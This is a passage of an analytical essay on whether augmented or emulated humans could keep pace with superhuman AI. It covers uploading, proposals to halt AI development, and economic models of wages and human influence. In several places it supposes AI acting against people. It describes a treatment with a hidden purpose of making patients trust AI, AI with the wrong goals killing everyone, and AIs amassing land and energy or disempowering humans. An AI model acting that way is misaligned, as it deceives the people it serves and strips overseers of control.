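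Copying could matter even more than speed. An employer could train one em as an engineer and then copy it a thousand times. A busy em could make short-lived copies of itself, give each a task, and have them report back. Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive workers so heavily that most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand people. The technology would do little for everyone else's minds, and competition among the copies would push down wages.

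Some delays would remain. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which would feel like 50 seconds to an em at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson therefore expects ems to crowd together in dense cities. An em chemist would also have to wait for reactions, and a three-day reaction would feel like eight years.

Running faster would also cost more. Running the Digital Twin Brain at 1,000 times human speed instead of one sixty-fifth would take 65,000 times as much computing power. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's trends, the same budget would buy that speed in 18 to 31 years for this model, which has very simple neurons.

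A thousandfold speed-up would be a far larger gain than any drug or implant. But by the formula for time gained, it would delay AI overtaking ems by only about three years if AI ability doubled every 3.6 months. Ems would keep getting faster as computers improved, but on those hardware trends their speed would double only every 13 to 23 months, so the ratio of AI to em ability would double every four to five months.

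AI can improve faster than its hardware because developers also change its design. They can give a model a larger working memory, retrain it from scratch or discard the whole architecture. An emulation starts out with the brain's design, including its small working memory. Emulation is attractive because people don't have to understand the brain to copy it, but they might then have no idea how to improve the copy.

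Hanson's ems would be easier to experiment on than biological people, because a researcher could save a copy, change something, test the result and restore the original if it went wrong. This trial and error could teach researchers a lot about improving minds, though every failed version might be a person who suffered from the failure. The more successful changes an em accumulated, the less its design would resemble a human brain.

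### Chalmers's four options

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), sets out four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superhuman AI:

- **Extinction:** humans die out.
- **Isolation:** humans survive but live apart from the machines.
- **Inferiority:** humans live alongside the machines as lesser minds.
- **Integration:** humans become superintelligent too.

Extinction is clearly undesirable. Chalmers compares isolation to cutting a society off from the world's culture and technology, and worries that inferiority would make human lives less significant, so he favours integration. Someone who thinks keeping pace does not matter would object that inferiority need not be so bad, since people already lead worthwhile lives alongside others who far outperform them at nearly everything they do.

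Chalmers concludes that integration will probably require uploading, his term for moving a mind from a brain to a computer. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he argues that to match the speed and capacity of machines, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". They might replace the brain's parts gradually, or scan the brain and load the result into a computer. They could then enhance the new system. Neurons are slow, which supports his reasoning. But if Chalmers is right, people could keep pace only by uploading, and they might not survive it.

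### Whether the person survives

Suppose a scanner could copy someone's brain without harming it. The copy would wake up with all the person's memories and claim to be that person, while the original was still sitting in the scanner. Most people would say the copy was somebody else. Destroying the original a moment later would not seem to change who the copy is, which suggests that a destructive scan kills the person.

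Gradual replacement suggests instead that a person could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a brain each month with devices that do the same job, and the patient stays awake and notices no difference. After 100 months the brain is entirely artificial. If the patient died along the way, there should have been a month when it happened, but no month looks different from any other. The patient could have faded away gradually while still reporting that everything was fine, but Chalmers thinks this is implausible. He finds the argument for survival fairly convincing and considers gradual uploading the safest kind.

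The two arguments are hard to accept together, because both procedures could end with the same program on the same computer. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to say that survival depends on how the program got there.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues against the view that a person is a pattern of information, which many supporters of uploading assume. A computer could run the same pattern twice, and the two resulting people could not both be the original. She concludes that survival also requires a continuous path through space and time, which a brain has and an uploaded file lacks.

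Schneider's objection also applies to people who are never uploaded. If a person is a pattern, an enhancement that changes enough of the pattern ends the person. Losing a nail-biting habit is clearly safe and replacing most of one's memories and ways of thinking clearly isn't, but nobody has a principled way to say how much change is too much. She adds that nobody knows whether artificial parts can support consciousness. If they can't, a patient whose brain was gradually replaced might stop being conscious while the devices kept producing normal behaviour.

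Derek Parfit gave the best-known answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. Someone who splits into two copies can't be the same person as both, but each copy continues the person's mental life as fully as a single copy would have. It would be strange to call this outcome a failure just because there are two copies instead of one. On this view, it matters little whether an upload is strictly the same person, and a destructive scan could be about as good as ordinary survival.

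Parfit's view makes copying less frightening, but it offers less reassurance about fast enhancement. He distinguished the direct connections between a person at two particular times from continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain of such connections. If 99% of someone's direct connections survive each month, 30% remain after ten years, and the chain is still intact. If only 90% survive each month, 28% remain after one year. An em that redesigned itself quickly enough to keep up with AI might share very little with the original human within a few years, even if it was still continuous with that person.

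### AI before emulated people

Research on brain emulation could produce new kinds of AI well before it copied a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom list emulating a generic human brain, with the full range of human behaviour and learning, as an earlier milestone than emulating a specific individual. Such a system would be an AI with human-level abilities, but it would not augment anyone because it would have no one's memories.

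Developers might not need even that much, because a company that had worked out how the cortex learns could use the method in a system otherwise unlike a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful for pattern recognition and AI. The virtual flies show how easily engineers can fill the gaps in a brain model with trained software when they only need something that works. A commercial AI would not need the accurate detail that an emulation needs to preserve a person.

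Bostrom later turned this into a warning in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a push for emulation could first produce AI that borrowed parts of the brain's design and that its creators poorly understood. The warning is somewhat weaker now, because developers have made AI very capable with little help from brain scans. They might also learn less from a faithful copy of a brain than Bostrom feared, if nobody could work out why it was intelligent.

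AI now contributes more to brain emulation than it gains from it. Programs such as PATHFINDER already do most of the neuron tracing once done by hand, and a superhuman AI might solve the remaining problems in years instead of decades. People could then run their minds on computers much sooner than today's mapping costs suggest, but they would be relying on an AI that had already surpassed them.

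## Proposals to augment people before building superhuman AI

Some of the people who are surest that humans can't keep pace with AI still want to augment humans. They want augmented people to work out how to build superhuman AI safely, though they don't expect them to compete with it, and they want everyone else to stop building it in the meantime.

### Halting AI to buy time

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known supporters of this plan. *Resources for Chapter 13*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development. The ban would give people time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are safe for humans. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the same source, argues that the problem is probably solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and could easily think they had succeeded when they had not.

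Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept thinking they had learned to turn lead into gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

A calculation shows why judgment matters. Suppose that one alignment proposal in 100 would work, and that researchers accept every good proposal but also 20% of the bad ones. For every 100 proposals, they accept one good one and about 20 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has only a 5% chance of working. If they accepted only one in 1,000 bad proposals, that chance would rise to 91%. Thinking faster would not raise it if they still accepted 20% of the bad proposals.

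Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own biases and stop expecting bad ideas to work. They point out that Einstein arrived at general relativity from very little evidence. But he spent roughly his last thirty years on an unsuccessful unified theory of physics, so even his intelligence didn't guarantee good judgment about his own ideas, and we can only guess whether another step or two would.

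Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have augmented people than AIs work on AI alignment, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Augmented people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such people might try to seize power, so they would want to start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work within a well-designed institution. If Anyone Builds It adds that smarter people might also be better at designing treaties and social norms, and that faster progress in science and medicine would weaken the case for rushing to build AI.

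Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan requires a halt to AI development, because augmented researchers would need years or decades to do their work. If the stronger genetic methods took ten years to develop, the children took 25 years to grow up and train, and they then needed 20 years to solve the problem, the halt would have to last 55 years.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for about that long, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons in that time. A ban on AI that failed as often would not be good enough if a single superhuman AI could kill everyone. A method of augmentation that worked on adults could shorten the wait, though none tested so far comes close to producing another Einstein. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people who dislike augmentation can still support the halt, because augmentation is only one of several ways to use the time.

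### The horse and the Model T

*If Anyone Builds It* says that without a halt to AI development, augmented humans could no more compete with a superintelligence than a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology could have competed with the Ford Model T, which went on sale that year.

The comparison is apt partly because the Model T was not especially fast. It could reach a little over 40 miles per hour, while the fastest racehorses can reach about 44 over a short distance. But the car could keep going for hours and, unlike a horse, didn't need feeding when idle. Ford also cut its price from $850 to less than $300 by the mid-1920s, while a horse still took years to raise. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Augmented people could likewise match AI's peak performance and still lose out because AI is cheaper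 and more numerous.

The analogy assumes that augmentation today is about as primitive as cyborg horses would have been in 1908, and the evidence on drugs and implants mostly supports that. But it has no bearing on whether the halt is a good idea, because people can decide whether to build superhuman AI, a choice horses never had about cars. Augmented researchers would also only have to solve the alignment problem once, before superhuman AI existed, rather than compete with it every day as horses did with cars.

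### Why machines would probably come first

Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that AI would probably arrive before radically enhanced humans. He took the extreme case of scanning a person into a computer and upgrading the copy. Anyone able to do this would have far more computing power than a brain and very detailed pictures of the brain's circuits. To improve the copy, they would also have to understand how those circuits produce intelligence. He thought they would then find it easier to build an AI.

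Brains also did not evolve to be modified. Their parts work together within narrow limits, and Yudkowsky noted that a change in the balance of chemical messengers can trigger schizophrenia. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 differs from taking a Nobel laureate beyond the human range, where there is no healthy example to copy. He compared enhancing a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the aircraft and then have it upgrade the bird.

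He appears to have been right about the order but not the reason, since AI turned out to need much less understanding of intelligence than he expected. That strengthens his conclusion, because improving a brain still requires a great deal of that understanding.

In 2008, Yudkowsky said he would not rely on augmented humans to solve alignment, because that strategy would fail catastrophically if augmentation took longer to develop than AI. He still expects augmentation to take longer, so the plan he now supports would stop AI development to give augmentation time.

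Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the same routes. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought brain emulation and biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough gradual progress, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve a sudden jump. He expected most of the routes to lead to machine superintelligence eventually, because people with enhanced minds would build it.

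Bostrom wanted enhancement to come first, even though he didn't think it would let people keep up with machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that machines can ultimately process far more information than any biological brain, however enhanced. He added that enhancement would bring forward the day when machines overtake people, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He thought this was worth accepting to have more competent people in charge of the transition. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather avoid speeding up AI, so they want AI development halted before people are enhanced.

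### Safer AI or more people building it

Benson-Tilsen has examined this trade-off in the most detail. The people he hopes to create would be seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, which corresponds to an IQ of 205. If intelligence followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in 780 billion would reach that level. Only about 117 billion people have ever been born, so probably nobody has reached it. No test can measure an IQ of 205, so the figure is best understood to mean smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

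Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) lists reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower the risk of extinction from AI. The main one is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Someone can cause a nuclear meltdown without knowing how to run a reactor, and Benson-Tilsen thinks dangerous AI is likewise easier to build than safe AI. If so, extra intelligence should do more to make AI safe than to make it dangerous. He also expects that millions of geniuses curing diseases would give people less reason to gamble on AI, and that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger sooner.

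He adds a version of Bostrom's reversal test, which asks whether a change in the opposite direction would be an improvement. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be the best one, then raising intelligence should reduce it. But a critic could reject the first step, because a less intelligent population would probably take longer to invent superhuman AI and might never manage it.

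*HIA and X-risk part 2*, from January 2026, lists arguments against augmenting human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen doubts many of them but says that some give him real pause. The most important is that many of the resulting geniuses would work on building AI. The work pays well, is prestigious and suits people who like hard technical puzzles, and very able people already choose it despite public warnings.

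Augmented people may also help AI research more than alignment research. A company can run thousands of AI experiments at once, see which ones work and combine the results. Alignment researchers can't experiment on a superhuman AI that doesn't exist yet, and their ideas often rule out solutions instead of producing them. Regulation might benefit least, because greater intelligence can't shorten the time it takes to persuade the public and negotiate treaties. Regulators can find the huge data centres that train today's models, but developing new theoretical ideas might take only a few clever people with ordinary computers, who would be harder to find.

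*HIA and X-risk part 2* describes a thought experiment in which a three-year-old gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous if they didn't. Raising IQ without raising wisdom could have a similar result. One commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and observed that almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Replies lowered the estimate to six or seven million, which hardly affects the point.

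Benson-Tilsen usually answers such worries by saying that addressing them also takes intelligence. For example, working out why society steers clever people into dangerous research is hard. He may be right, but he could say the same about any harm, and it doesn't help if the harm comes before the solution.

The two lists are easier to compare with some numbers. Suppose that, at today's pace, superhuman AI is ten years of research away and a solution to alignment is 100. If augmentation made both kinds of research five times as fast, they would take two years and 20. AI would still come first, and it would come sooner. In general, if *A* and *C* are the years of work left on alignment and on AI, and augmentation speeds them up by factors of *a* and *c*, alignment finishes first only if:

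*a*/*c* > *A*/*C*

Without a halt, alignment research would have to speed up more than ten times as much as AI research in this scenario, whereas equal speed-ups are enough with a halt. Before AI research resumed, alignment researchers would need a lead that would take ordinary researchers 90 years to build. If researchers five times as productive took over after 25 years, they could do the remaining 65 years' work in 13, and the halt could end after 38 years. The benefit of augmentation would be even larger if ordinary researchers could never solve the problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

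Whether augmentation lowers the risk depends heavily on what people do about AI in the meantime, and also on who gets augmented. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a carefully chosen team, which would avoid producing more AI builders but would give a few people great power. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and probably wrong. His version therefore carries a much greater risk of producing more AI builders.

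### If AI arrives within fifteen years

A more basic objection is that superhuman AI will arrive before any enhanced children grow up. In an *FAQ* published in August 2026, Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic methods would be "almost totally useless" if superhuman AI came within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be more than about 80% confident that it will.

He argues that today's models get most of their abilities from imitating human work, and that people still learn from far fewer examples and are better at inventing concepts. He also does not expect AI to speed up the most important AI research much, because writing code never held that research back.

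He also argues that even a small chance that superhuman AI is a long way off makes the work worthwhile. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that superhuman AI arrives and kills everyone, and that augmented people will eventually find a way to remove the danger. If they find it in year 40 instead of year 50, the benefit is the chance that AI would have arrived in between. Benson-Tilsen calculates this for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the last row adds 20%.

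| Yearly chance of superhuman AI | Chance it arrives within 15 years | Chance it has not arrived after 25 years | Risk removed by a solution ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 28% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 79% | 7% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 96% | 0.4% | 0.01 |

Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be an enormous benefit. But the last column assumes that augmented people are certain to find a solution. If they had a one in five chance, the 5.2-point reduction would shrink to about one point, and a one-point reduction would shrink to 0.2.

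The argument therefore depends on which row is most accurate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, which is compatible with any of the rows. The evidence from 2026 points towards the lower ones. METR's time horizons now double in under four months, and AI systems have settled mathematical problems that experts had worked on for decades. The new inequality in the proof of Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture is hard to dismiss as imitation. AI's help with research probably also explains the recent speed-up at Anthropic, contrary to what Benson-Tilsen expected.

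None of this proves that superhuman AI is close. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up from its own use of AI, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check its answers. Benson-Tilsen may be right that some essential idea is still missing, but AI systems now help to look for missing ideas, so the wait may not be long. Being 80% confident that superhuman AI will arrive within 15 years is easier to defend now than in August.

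A halt would change these odds far more than faster biotechnology would. If a halt cut the yearly chance of superhuman AI arriving from 10% to 2%, the chance of reaching year 25 without it would rise from 7% to 60%. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a halt is a top priority, but asks what people would do with one. If augmented people are the solution, getting them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. He also points out that very few people work on augmentation, so one more would make a bigger difference there than in AI safety, where there may be thousands.

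Benson-Tilsen doesn't think short timelines favour adult methods either. Researchers can learn which genes matter from people already alive, but each new treatment for adults would need its own trial, which could take months or years. Animals can't replace human volunteers, because no animal test shows whether a treatment would make a person cleverer. He says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to enhance adults, but nobody has started one.

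### Augmentation delivered by advanced AI

If AI is going to arrive before people can be augmented, it could do the augmenting. The 2023 forum post *We have to Upgrade* estimated that people would lose control of AI in about six years but would need about 15 to upgrade their minds. Shulman (2023) replied in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up for no more than "a few weeks or months". In Shulman's view, their main value would be helping people make better early decisions, such as how to align the first advanced AIs. Those AIs could then quickly develop much stronger technologies, including whole brain emulation. A commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's March 2026 appeal for more work on augmentation, likewise proposed building safe AI first and then asking it for augmentation.

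Using AI to speed up research would help some methods more than others. If genetic enhancement needs 10 years of research and another 20 for the children to grow up, an AI that did the research instantly would only cut the total from 30 years to 20. Brain emulation and effective treatments for adults wouldn't involve that wait, so AI could speed them up far more.

The AI would have to be either under human control or well disposed towards people. Shulman warns against letting an AI that people don't trust read and write to human brains. Even a treatment that worked might have a hidden purpose. If it made patients both cleverer and more trusting of AI, they would probably say they were delighted with it. People could guard against this by treating a few volunteers first, making the changes reversible, and having untreated people judge the results. But these precautions would take years, during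 which the AI would keep improving.

Relying on AI to develop augmentation also means solving alignment without augmented people, which Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't do. Anyone who agrees with them would need augmented people to make the AI safe, so they couldn't rely on that AI to provide the augmentation. The plan makes more sense to someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, or expects moderately capable AI to help solve it. A middle course would be to keep the halt and use only narrow AI systems built for biology, which Yudkowsky and Soares think might speed up work on augmentation.

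People would also need enough power to get the augmentation. If a company or government controlled the AI, it could reserve the best enhancements for its own members or sell them at a price few could afford. Emulated people would need computers to run on, and the owners of those computers might prefer to use them for more AI. A generous AI could augment people who had no power, but they would depend on its continued generosity, and it could decide how capable they became.

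Finally, people would need a reason to want augmentation. Once machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a cleverer person has little more to offer an employer than anyone else. Some people would still want to understand mathematics for themselves, just as people still study chess although a phone can beat them. But chess players mostly want to beat one another, and an amateur can enjoy the game without playing like an engine. People might take a safe pill for these reasons, but few would have their brains replaced.

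The wish to check what the AI is doing is the motive that does require something close to equality with it. This wish is strongest in people who don't trust the AI, who also have the most reason to refuse an operation it designed. People who trust it completely could safely accept the operation but would need it much less.

If all these conditions held, people might eventually catch up. Physical laws limit how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, so an AI close to those limits would improve slowly, and emulated people could keep gaining on it. It is unclear how much of the original people would be left, but the augmentation argument is strictly only that the gap in ability might not last forever.

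The argument's reasoning would still have failed, because AI, not people, would be designing the augmentation. People could close the gap only if the AI, or whoever controlled it, let them.

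## What partial augmentation would mean for income and influence

Most augmentation methods tried or proposed so far would leave people more capable than they are today but still behind machines. Augmented people might earn a good living anyway. Employers already pay millions of workers for jobs that somebody else could do better, and the theory of comparative advantage, which dates from the early nineteenth century, explains why.

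### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others would to do it. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything has a comparative advantage in something, because the machine's time has other uses.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an AI that can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value, so the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient.

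Trade leaves both sides better off than they would be without it, but as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out, it doesn't guarantee the doctor a living wage. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until a day's food and housing cost more than the doctor earns from a day of appointments, the doctor could not live on that income, even with a comparative advantage in medicine.

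The example also depends on computing power being scarce. If companies built data centres until the computing power for an AI appointment cost only $50, the AI would do both appointments and engineering. Nobody would then pay more than $10 for a human appointment, if five of those do as much good as one by the AI. Smith replies that computing power would never become worthless, because a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for it. He worries more that AI could take the land and energy people need, and favours laws to limit data centres' use of both.

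### Pay tied to the price of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in an economy where AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. People and machines can both contribute to each kind of work:

work done = human labour + computing power / *α*

Here *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and supplementary if it can, which may be true of hospitality and the arts.

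Comparative advantage might seem to imply that people would keep some of the bottlenecks to themselves. But the supply of human labour is limited, so any bottleneck left to people would hold back everything else. Companies would eventually use machines for all of them. People could still do the same work alongside the machines, but computing power would set their pay:

highest wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

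People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than this, because employers would automate the work if hiring people cost more than automating it. In Smith's example, replacing the human doctor takes a fifth of the computing power used for an AI appointment. The doctor can therefore charge at most $400 when the computing power for an appointment costs $2,000, and $10 when it costs $50.

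As computing power grows, the economy grows with it but wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. By those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and eight million times the computing power of all computers. Computers would catch up in 16 to 23 years if their total power doubled every year, and sooner if AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

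Restrepo argues that total wages would still be higher than in an economy without AI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn more than the AI economy pays them. The argument requires that skill and computing power be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and energy, its members would have to outbid AI companies to get them.

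The comparison also starts from an economy with no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that it therefore doesn't show whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the past, wages have fallen when automation mostly took over workers' most expert tasks.

### How long a tripled output lasts

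Restrepo's wage ceiling makes it possible to put a value on partial augmentation. Suppose that the computing power needed to replace an hour of someone's work costs $60, and that this cost halves every year. If augmentation triples the worker's output, then after *t* years:

highest hourly wage = $60 × 3 / 2^*t*

The ceiling returns to $60 when 2^*t* = 3, after log₂(3), or about 1.6, years. This is the earlier formula for how much time a one-off gain adds, applied to pay instead of ability.

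| Years after augmentation | Highest wage without it | Highest wage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $180 |
| 1 | $30 | $90 |
| 1.6 | $20 | $60 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| 5 | $1.88 | $5.63 |

The delay depends on how quickly machine work gets cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power. This is like halving the cost about every seven and a half months, and at that rate the advantage of tripling a person's output would last only a year. But they report that the price of a given level of processor performance fell by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 48% a year in the decade before 2004. If algorithms stopped improving and chips got cheaper by 8% a year, the advantage would last 13 years.

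In Restrepo's model, the cost of having AI do a person's work eventually stops falling, because every kind of work needs a minimum amount of computing power and computing power always has a price. After that, tripling someone's output would permanently triple the highest wage they could earn.

Some work might escape the ceiling because people want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine machines replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what makes sport worth watching. Restrepo doubts this applies widely, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Augmentation might reduce the value of such work, as doping does in sport.

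People might also keep the jobs of setting goals for AI and checking its work, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the areas where people have an advantage will shrink. Automation can also be too expensive to be worthwhile. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at some visual tasks, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. People would stay cheaper for 20 years only if automation started out about a million times more expensive than human labor, so the estimate presumably concerns very small jobs.

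Finally, augmentation could keep improving. If it doubled the worker's output every year, the highest wage would stay at its starting level, but if it raised output by only 50% a year, that wage would fall by a quarter each year. AI tools may improve quickly enough to prevent that fall, but employers have no reason to pay a worker for what the tool could do alone. Evidence from chess and medicine suggests that what the person adds can shrink to almost nothing.

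### Competition for land and energy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) see the division of income as the main economic problem AI creates. New technology enriches its inventors and changes what different kinds of labour and property earn. If machines can replace workers and companies can always build more machines, labour is no longer scarce, and in the long run the gains go to the owners of whatever nobody can produce more of, such as land.

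A government could in principle tax land to compensate everyone who lost out. The tax wouldn't discourage production, because it wouldn't reduce the amount of land.

Epoch AI's article gives a simple model of how scarce land holds wages down:

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (including AI workers), *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow *x*-fold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by *x*^(−*c*). With *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve wages unless technology improved.

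Partial augmentation would protect wages for much longer in this model. A person whose output had tripled would earn at least the original wage until labour and capital had grown 59,000-fold, which would take about 16 years if both doubled every year. The 1.6-year figure therefore depends on machine work becoming cheaper relative to everything else, not just more plentiful.

The article's author expects better technology to support wages only for a time, because technology has physical limits. When human wages fall below what people need to survive, the workforce eventually shrinks and wages recover. AI workers might need less energy than people do, so they could keep working for wages that people couldn't survive on. The author guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

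Korinek and Stiglitz consider what could happen if AI systems operated independently and accumulated resources for themselves. People would benefit from trade at first, but as the AIs multiplied, they would push up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford enough of either, or decided they couldn't afford children. One remedy would be to give people land and permanent energy rights that they could not sell, creating what Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation". The ban on selling matters because AIs might outbid any human buyer, and people might be too impatient to refuse.

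### Institutions that stop needing people

Falling wages could also cost people influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%.

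If AI took over this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would find it harder to force them to. Strikers have little leverage over a company that can run without them, and a government with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse an order. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and states that kept people in charge could lose out to rivals that didn't.

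A basic income would solve only part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Something similar has already happened in rentier states, countries that live mostly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison, but it wrongly groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, than to absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, perhaps because its institutions were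 already strong. That supports the advice in *Position* to tax AI early, while governments still need their citizens.

Partial augmentation could slow people's loss of influence by keeping them useful for longer and helping them understand laws and markets that AI had made more complicated. But it might not be worth paying for. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI is likely to take over, and the tripled-output example shows why. For someone earning the highest possible wage over a 2,000-hour year, tripling output would initially add $240,000 a year. Over 30 years, that would total $7.2 million if machine costs stayed the same, but only about $350,000 if they halved every year.

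Augmenting only a few people could even speed up the loss of influence for everyone else. A government that could run its ministries and army with AI and ten thousand augmented officials would need the rest of the population less. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, ordinary people are protected because institutions need so many of them, and a few brilliant officials would not provide the same protection.

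It can also be hard to tell augmentation from replacement, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. A ministry official who approves whatever an AI recommends may look augmented, but the ministry would make the same decisions without that official.

Their own proposals include a form of augmentation by outside tools, in which AI delegates would represent people's interests and keep up with other AIs. The owner of a delegate would not need to be clever but would need the delegate to be loyal. A column in Mint similarly argues that whether brain implants benefit or exploit their users depends largely on who controls the interface.

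### Ownership, law and votes

Many people have a secure place in society without matching others' mental abilities or doing paid work. Retired people live on pensions and savings, and a small child can inherit a house. Property and law protect both, and retired people can also vote. If these protections also hold against superhuman AI, people may not need to keep pace with it.

Property could replace wages as a source of income. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that he and Hanson came to agree almost completely that wages will fall to subsistence for both people and machines, but that people will still consume much more than that. That would require income from something other than work. People who own nothing would need help, and Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

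Ownership protects income better than it protects influence. Suppose that someone's investments grow by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 20%. After 20 years the investments are worth 2.7 times as much, but their size relative to the economy has fallen by 93%. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

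Votes offer more direct control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose that ability and have no realistic way to regain it. They can keep it without being as clever as whoever they delegate to, just as voters can replace a government without understanding economics as well as its advisers do.

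Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In Jedlička's view, people who expected to lose their influence would probably organize to prevent it, and the conflict could slow or reverse the spread of AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrived. This is plausible, since people have often fought hard against losing power. But strikes and protests work best while institutions still need the people taking part, so late opposition might fail.

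The law could also give AIs a reason to leave people alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that under today's law, people and AIs would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though conflict would hurt both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides can gain from peaceful trade. AIs would have less reason to keep the peace if human work became nearly worthless to them. Partial augmentation would help a little by making people more valuable to trade with.

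All these protections depend on someone enforcing them. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the people who enforced property rights throughout history were not always the most intelligent, but a two-year-old could not enforce them against adults. A two-year-old can still own a house because adults uphold the law. People who had fallen far behind AI would similarly depend on AIs that obeyed the law, or on whoever controlled those AIs, even if augmentation had tripled people's output.

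### Augmented and unaugmented people

Augmentation could also make people more unequal. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that human intelligence varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. If enhancement were for sale, the richest people might become many times as productive as everyone else. They would have to keep buying upgrades to stay ahead of one another, and could eventually become, in effect, a separate species.

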